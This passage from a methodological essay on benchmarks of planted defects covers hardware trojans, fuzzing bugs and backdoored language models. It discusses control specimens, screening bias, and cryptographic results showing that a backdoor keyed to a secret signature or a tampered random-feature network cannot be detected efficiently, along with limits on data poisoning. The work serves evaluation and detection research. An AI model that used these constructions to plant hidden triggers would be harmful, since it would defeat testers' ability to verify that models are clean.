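The first five checks test the defect, and the sixth tests whether detectors respond to it. A control insertion is planted the same way but has no working trigger, so a detector that flags it has probably found a trace of the planting.

In hardware, the two versions of the four-gate circuit form a good pair because they differ in one connection. The builder should prove that the control's trigger is dead and confirm that synthesis hasn't deleted it. If synthesis has deleted the trigger, the detector receives an ordinary clean circuit, and the comparison no longer tests for traces.

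Controls are harder to design for models, because poisoned training data can leave more than one trace. One control dataset could contain the trigger phrase as often as the poisoned data does, but always with the correct answer. Another could contain the payload as often, but spread over inputs that have nothing in common. In an ASR test, a model trained on either dataset must produce the payload no more often with the trigger than without it. The matched models that Hughes and colleagues trained without poisoned examples control for fine-tuning, but not for these traces.

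Suppose a builder makes 50 pairs, each with a working trojan and its control. A detector flags 45 of the trojans, 40 of the controls and 5 of 50 clean hosts. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate on clean hosts is 10%, but it distinguishes the trojan from the control in only a few pairs. Say it flags only the trojan in six pairs and only the control in one. A detector that couldn't tell trojans from controls would still produce a split at least this favourable one time in 16, so there is little evidence that this one responds to working triggers.

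Hazimeh and colleagues tried to prevent one such trace in Magma. Each of its bugs comes with code that reports when the bug has been triggered. An "if" statement in that code would add a branch to the program, and since many fuzzers look for new branches, it would lead them to the bug. The code instead calculates the condition every time and writes the result to memory without branching. A control can also reveal traces that Hazimeh and colleagues had not anticipated.

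### Screening favours easy defects

Checking entries also changes which kinds of defect end up in a benchmark. In the tests by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, 52% of the candidates worked when the trigger bytes had affected fewer than ten of the program's decisions, compared with 12% when they had affected a thousand or more. Most of the bugs that passed therefore had triggers with little effect on the rest of the program.

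A fuzzer is also more likely to find a bug that more input values can trigger. In another test, a fuzzer had five hours to find each bug. It found none of the 12 bugs that needed one exact four-byte value, but 9 of the 12 that accepted about one value in 16. A builder who kept only the bugs the fuzzer found would have rejected the other 15, though all 24 worked.

Hazimeh and colleagues acknowledge that confirming Magma's bugs by fuzzing could favour bugs fuzzers can find. They consider this harmless because any new input found to trigger a bug can be added to the benchmark. But a bug that no fuzzer can trigger would stay unconfirmed, however serious it was. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports that fuzzers find LAVA's bugs with simple techniques, and that even the harder versions differ significantly from bugs programmers make by accident.

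A trojan's builder can avoid part of this problem by testing the known trigger instead of searching for it, but a strict minimum attack success rate (ASR) would still exclude weak triggers.

### No practical test proves a model clean

The same methods can't confirm that a clean model has no trigger, because an attacker chooses a trigger that ordinary inputs don't contain. If a builder runs a million ordinary inputs without seeing anything wrong, that shows only that the rate of bad behaviour on such inputs is probably below 3 in a million.

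Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, better testing can't solve this problem. They describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company could keep a secret way to get any application approved, such as changing the last few digits of the requested amount.

Their first result covers a tester who can only query the model. It assumes, as most cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The attacker adds a check to the model for a digital signature, which anyone can verify but only someone with the secret key can produce. No efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. This works for any training method, but the added check may be visible to someone who inspects the model's weights.

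The second result covers a tester who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a training method called Random Fourier Features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of the sum over i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker picks gᵢ and bᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input then reverses the sign of the cosines, which reverses the model's answer.

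The theorem states that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish such a network from an honestly trained one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. An algorithm that could tell the networks apart could be used to solve the lattice problems efficiently, which cryptographers believe is impossible.

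The theorem doesn't rule out a detector with unlimited computing time. It covers a shallow network, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They prove a similar result for another type of shallow network, under a different assumption, but leave open whether either backdoor would survive further training by gradient descent. Anyone who has both an ordinary input and its triggered version can also easily recover the key from the difference between them.

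Most benchmark trojans enter through poisoned data, and Kaneko shows that this route is more limited. If a model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of its training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be planted this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the triggers were based on a hard secret-key rule. A benchmark builder who chose such a trigger would therefore plant a trojan that doesn't work.

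Kaneko's result doesn't help certify that a model is clean, because the defender needs examples of triggered inputs. It also doesn't conflict with Goldwasser and colleagues' paper, where the attacker tampers with the random numbers or the model itself. A "clean" label therefore has to be based on how the builder trained the model, including where the random numbers came from.

### What to publish with each entry

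Magma's files include 19,739 inputs that made programs crash, but Riom and colleagues couldn't use them to confirm particular vulnerabilities because nothing linked each input to a bug or to the program needed to run it. Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues have since added a mode that collects triggering inputs together with crash logs (*The Impact of Magma*, 2026). The records also need dates and versions, because by the time of this update 57 of the 138 older bugs no longer applied to the current programs.

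A record for a trojan could look like this, with invented figures for a language model:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Files | Checksums of the specimen and its host |
| Recipe | Training data, settings, random seed and software versions |
| Trigger | Exact phrase, where it goes in the prompt, and the test prompts |
| Payload | Exact answer, and the script that recognises it |
| Payload with the trigger | Specimen 122 of 124, host 0 of 124 |
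| Payload without the trigger | Specimen 0 of 299, host 0 of 299 |
| Near misses | 7 of 100 with one word changed |
| General ability | 64.1% on a standard exam, host 64.8% |
| After 4-bit quantization | 103 of 124 |
| After fine-tuning | Not tested |
| Control | File name, and 0 of 124 with the trigger |
| Related entries | Names of all specimens with the same host or recipe |

For a circuit, the record would replace most of the counts with a test bench, the solver's results and an input sequence that starts from reset. It should also state the solver's assumptions, such as whether it could set the flip-flops freely. If a language model is used to judge the payload, the record should include that model's error rates.

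The builder should also label each entry "works", "proved inert" or "not confirmed", and publish how many attempts across the whole benchmark failed each check.
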